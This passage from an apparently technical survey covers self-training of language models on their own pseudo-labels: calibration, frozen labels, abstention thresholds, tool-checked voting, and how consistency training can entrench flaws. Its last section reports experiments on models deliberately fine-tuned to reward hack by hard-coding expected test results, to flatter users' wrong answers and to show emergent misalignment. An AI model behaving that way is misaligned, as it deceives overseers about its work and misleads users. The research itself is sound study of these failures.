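Token probabilities can become overconfident too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two small Llama-based models answer the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, then comment on their own answers and revise them over several rounds. The ECE tended to rise over the rounds, and high-confidence answers were correct less often in the fifth round than in the first.

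This is only indirect evidence about self-training, because most of the experiments changed the prompt and not the model. Each new answer depended on the model's earlier answers and comments, and that alone may make it more confident in its answers. The one experiment with fine-tuning used an existing dataset about correcting mistakes, not labels that the model had selected. Compared with the simplest prompts, fine-tuning improved both accuracy and calibration for the weaker model, Llama-2-7B-chat, and worsened both for the stronger one.

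Huang and colleagues then combined the rounds of revision with a form of temperature scaling. They report in the abstract that recalibrating after every round worked best, but in the introduction, results and conclusion they favour revising first and recalibrating once at the end. That order gave a markedly lower ECE than recalibrating after every round or calibrating only at the start. Calibrating only at the start worked poorly, and for Llama-2 the ECE then rose higher than with no calibration.

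Recalibrating after training helps users of the finished model, but it doesn't change which pseudo-labels were selected during training. It also can't restore a confidence ranking that training has erased.

### Frozen labels, early stopping and easier questions

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more prone to miscalibration, correlated errors and reward hacking as it depends less on independent evidence. Some proposed remedies add such evidence, while others only slow or break the feedback loop.

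Keeping the labels fixed prevents the model from raising its reward by changing them. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model label all of DAPO by majority vote, stored the labels, and rewarded the model during training for matching them. Answering "1" to everything then earns a reward only where the stored label is 1. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best achieved with labels that changed during training.

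But frozen labels don't improve as the model does, so wrong ones stay wrong. Wilson and colleagues found that after only 20 steps, labels from the starting model were much less useful than labels from the current model. One compromise is to refresh the labels occasionally, much as slimIPL does in speech recognition.

Early stopping uses gold labels to find when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them was highest. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best then, so the held-out problems don't have to match the final task exactly, although all of these sets were competition maths. Early stopping keeps the gains made so far but doesn't correct any labels, and on DAPO the model still reached only about three quarters of what training with gold labels achieved.

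Some warning signs are visible without gold labels. The collapse on DAPO came with a sudden jump in reward and a jump in KL divergence. A simple program could also check whether unrelated questions are getting the same answer, but it would miss a model whose samples all agree on a different wrong answer for each question.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of DAPO. In one version, they chose the problems on which the starting model's samples agreed most. This is selection by confidence, with confidence measured once, before training could distort it. The model did not collapse in three passes through these problems, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with gold labels. Choosing the problems by the starting model's true accuracy, which requires gold labels, had a similar effect.

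This may only postpone the problem. In the version that used true accuracy, the reward quickly came close to 1 and settled around 0.9, so the model had little left to gain from becoming more consistent. Shafayat and colleagues accept that longer training could still lead to collapse.

### Abstaining when agreement is weak

A program can also refuse to name a correct answer when the vote is close. This matters more in reinforcement learning than one might expect, because a common algorithm, GRPO, gives weak majorities a lot of influence. It subtracts the average reward for a question and divides by the standard deviation. If a share f of the samples has the majority answer, each of those samples gets a push of

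√((1 − f) / f)

as Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show. Multiplying by f gives the combined push of all the samples with that answer, relative to the number drawn.

| Agreement (f) | Push per matching sample | Combined push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

A label with an agreement of 0.25 therefore changes the model more than one with 0.90, whereas weighting labels by confidence would do the opposite.

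Yan and colleagues accept a majority answer only if it appears in at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the second answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, they label no answer as correct, but the model still learns from negative labels. These mark an answer as wrong if it appears in less than 12.5% of the samples and those samples have above-average entropy. In one run on AMC, another set of competition maths problems, the negative labels were almost always right. Rare answers to hard problems are usually wrong, so identifying them as wrong is easier than finding the correct answer.

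With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 26.9% on AIME 2025 with the new method, compared with 16.8% with majority voting. On Minerva, a set of science problems that require calculation, accuracy with majority voting peaked at 14.5% and then fell sharply, while the new method reached 41.6%. The two methods performed about equally well on MATH-500, where the majority answer is usually correct.

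Removing one part of the method at a time shows how much abstaining contributes. These results are for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| Majority voting | 2.6% | 39.4% |
| Full method | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| Full method without abstaining | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| Full method without negative labels | 1.2% | 37.7% |

Abstaining without negative labels did worse than plain majority voting on both sets. If the program rejects most labels on hard questions, the model has little to learn from, as with the image classifiers whose threshold was too strict. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two on that set mean little.

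Abstaining also lowered accuracy when equivalent answers were written differently. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with the full method and 31.6% with majority voting. Yan and colleagues suggest that differences in rounding and notation split the votes for the correct answer, so it often missed the threshold.

The threshold can't filter out a wrong answer that most samples agree on. It may also filter less as training proceeds. In the AMC run, the proportion of majority answers accepted rose over time, which Yan and colleagues interpret as a sign of better reasoning. They may be right, since the labels in that run were more accurate than those from majority voting, but reinforcing wrong majority answers would also raise the proportion accepted.

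### Checking answers with tools

In the method Liao and colleagues propose, a second language model translates each sampled solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, that solution typically counts as five votes instead of one, so a minority answer can win.

Suppose six of ten solutions to the birdseed problem end in 91 cups because of arithmetic slips, and four end in the correct answer, 90. One of the six passes the check by mistake, and three of the four pass. If a solution that passes counts as five votes and one that fails counts as one, 91 gets 5 + 5 = 10 votes and 90 gets 15 + 1 = 16, so the label changes from 91 to 90.

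Tool checks improved on majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test set. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. On MATH-500, the same model's score rose only from 73.0% to 74.6%. Checking 16 samples per question gave 20.0% on AIME 2024 and used 60% fewer tokens than majority voting over 64 samples.

The second model was right about whether a solution was correct only 73% to 75% of the time, so solutions that fail its check still count in the vote. Counting only the solutions that passed was less reliable than giving them extra votes. When the checking model had only half a billion parameters, the labels became less stable than with plain voting.

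Python can catch an arithmetic error, but it can't tell whether a solution adds the right numbers. If a solution gives February 29 days instead of 28, the program will probably add 31, 31 and 29, get 91, and confirm the wrong answer. Tools help more when they can check the whole problem. Liao and colleagues also tried logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A logic solver can test a proposed answer against every statement in the puzzle. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5% with the solver, while majority voting lowered it to 48.6%.

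No comparable tool exists for most essays or advice. Facts fall somewhere in between, since a search can settle some of them.

### Selecting for behaviour

Selection can strengthen any trait that goes along with a high score, not just correctness. Africa and Mani (2026) prove this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* for methods that draw k outputs for a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one. If a trait never becomes less common as the score rises, the selected output is at least as likely to have it as a random one, and increasing k never weakens this effect. If the trait becomes less common as the score rises, selection makes it less likely.

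For example, suppose half of a model's outputs get a high score and half get a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring outputs flatter the user, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. A random output is flattering 40% of the time. If we sample four outputs and keep the one with the best score, it is a high-scoring output 15 times out of 16, so it is flattering 57.5% of the time. If the 60% and 20% were swapped, it would be flattering 22.5% of the time. Selecting by confidence raises purity for the same reason, with correctness in place of flattery.

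Africa and Mani tested seven training methods on 108 models that they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. All seven push a model to be consistent with itself. One keeps the most probable of three outputs, for example, and another keeps an answer only if it stays the same when the model writes it in a different format. The models had four kinds of flaw:

- **Reward hacking**, such as writing code that contains the expected test results instead of solving the task.
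- **Emergent misalignment**, which is harmful behaviour in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlations**, such as rating a restaurant review by whether it mentions "ambiance".
- **Sycophancy**, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

| Flaw | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
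| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Spurious correlations | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

The changes varied a lot in size. The strongest method trains a model so that its internal values stay the same whether or not the prompt contains a cue that triggers the flaw. It cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency strengthens behaviour that is already stable. The sycophantic outputs followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many different forms. Similarly, a wrong answer is least likely to be corrected when the model gives it every time.

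Selection explained less of this than the proposition might suggest. For most combinations of method and flaw, the flaw was about equally common at every score, so choosing the top-scoring output should have changed little. In a test on reward hacking, training on a single output per prompt worked as well as or better than choosing among several. Africa and Mani conclude that training on the model's own outputs may be the main cause, because those outputs differ as a group from what the model would normally write.

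Sycophancy was an exception. Training on one output per prompt, without any selection or rewriting, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points but sycophancy by only 0.7. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when the program kept the most probable of three outputs, and by 7.8 when the model rewrote its own drafts. It also rose when a separate reward model chose the outputs, so a model judging itself can't be the only cause.

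These flaws were artificial, and other language models did much of the grading. Among the Llama 3.1 models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in those that had only been pretrained before the flaw was added, and by almost nothing in those already trained to follow instructions. Model size may also matter, since in a smaller set of runs with 70-billion-parameter models, emergent misalignment disappeared but reward hacking became more common.
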